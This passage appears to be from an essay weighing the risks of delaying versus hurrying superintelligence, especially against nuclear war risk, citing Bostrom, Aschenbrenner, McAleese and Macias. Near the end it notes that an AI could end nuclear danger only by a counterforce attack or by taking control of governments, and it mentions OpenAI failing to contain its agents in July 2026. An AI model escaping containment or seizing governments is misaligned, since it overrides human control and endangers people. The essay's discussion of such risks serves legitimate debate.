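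Bostrom expects older people to gain most from an early launch, but they don't all want one. Haggstrom, who is 58, rejects Bostrom's conclusion in *full speed ahead* as "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom also left future generations for a later analysis, and including them would set a much lower limit on acceptable risk.

### Faster growth in general

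An argument from economics reaches a similar conclusion about technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner describes the present as a "time of perils", in which societies can build weapons that might end civilisation but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth might increase the danger at first but end it sooner. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the total would be about 10% over a century, but about 5% if the period lasted only fifty years.

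*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the latest version of this work, concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks stopping all technological progress would be safe, because existing weapons would remain.

It gives much less support to hurrying AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version limits the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, meaning that safety technology speeds up along with everything else. The newer paper also considers transition risk, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. Running the same dangerous experiments in half the time would leave the total risk unchanged if each experiment was as safe as before, but would double it if haste made each one twice as dangerous. Developers who hurry have less time to check their systems, so the second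 case seems more likely for superintelligence.

Economic growth may not make the world safer either. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post, objected that fear of conquest can make states spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that people can also spend a larger share of their present income on safety without faster economic growth.

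### Whether a delay would make AI safer

All these calculations assume that people would use a delay to make AI safer. If they got only a tenth of the expected benefit, the ten-year delay would save 0.1 points, and on the higher nuclear estimate it would only break even.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Work could move to secret military projects or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so progress would be sudden and harder to control when the pause ended. Pausing too early could also make people unwilling to accept another pause when they needed one.

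The timing of a delay may therefore matter more than its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before the system is widely used. A pause that short would expose people to much less nuclear risk than a ten-year delay. But the developer would have to stop just when the system is most valuable, and one with a lead of only a few months would have very little time before competitors caught up. The developer would also have to keep the system contained while studying it, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents in July 2026.

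### Nuclear danger on the way to superintelligence

The yearly risk of nuclear war changes over time, so today's risk may be a poor guide to how much nuclear danger a delay would add. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2035, a ten-year delay would expose people to the nuclear risk of 2035 to 2045. Someone who cites the wars of 2026 as a reason to hurry has to explain why the danger would still be as high in those years.

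AI could also increase the nuclear danger. Bostrom warns that systems close to superintelligence might raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war, and he treats this as a reason to keep a late pause short. But hurrying wouldn't avoid the problem, because the world would still have to go through the period when systems are close to superintelligence.

Suppose the approach of superintelligence creates a one-time 5% chance of war between nuclear powers, because one of them fears losing its second-strike capability. If a delay only postpones this crisis, the 5% is the same either way. But if governments use the ten years to agree on limits and protect their forces, and so cut the chance to 1%, the total risk with a delay is about 4.7%, with 3.7% from the ten extra years and 1% from the crisis. On these invented numbers, a delay would slightly reduce the risk of nuclear war, in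 addition to reducing the risk from AI.

### How AI would end the danger

Nobody has shown how a superintelligence would get rid of nuclear weapons. McAleese's definition of a safe superintelligence includes being powerful enough to remove all other risks. Macias thinks countries following an AI's advice would gain a decisive advantage, so other countries would have to follow it too. But a nuclear-armed rival might see that advantage as a reason to attack.

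An AI system might help governments check one another's arsenals or find terms that each could accept. But the governments would still have to agree, and the main obstacles to disarmament have been fear and distrust more than a lack of ideas. To disarm states against their will, an AI would have to either destroy their weapons before they could fire them, which is a counterforce attack, or take control of their governments, which is close to what people who worry about loss of control are trying to prevent.

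If superintelligence would remove only part of the nuclear danger, delaying it would cause proportionally fewer deaths. For example, if it halved the yearly risk, the 200 million average deaths in the earlier calculation would fall to 100 million, not far above the 82 million lives that safer AI would save.

McAleese thinks the best argument for hurrying AI is the risk from other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens. He uses Ord's estimates to put their combined existential risk at about 8% this century, or about 0.08% a year if spread evenly. That is close to the break-even rate of 0.11%. But AI may make pathogens easier to design, so faster AI development could increase this risk before a superintelligence arrived to reduce it. McAleese would slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

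The same approach could work for nuclear war. Macias suggests missile defences and artificial food as further protection. More than 90% of the deaths in the largest modelled war come from hunger, so larger food reserves and ways to grow food in little sunlight could prevent many of them. Governments could start on both without waiting for superintelligence.
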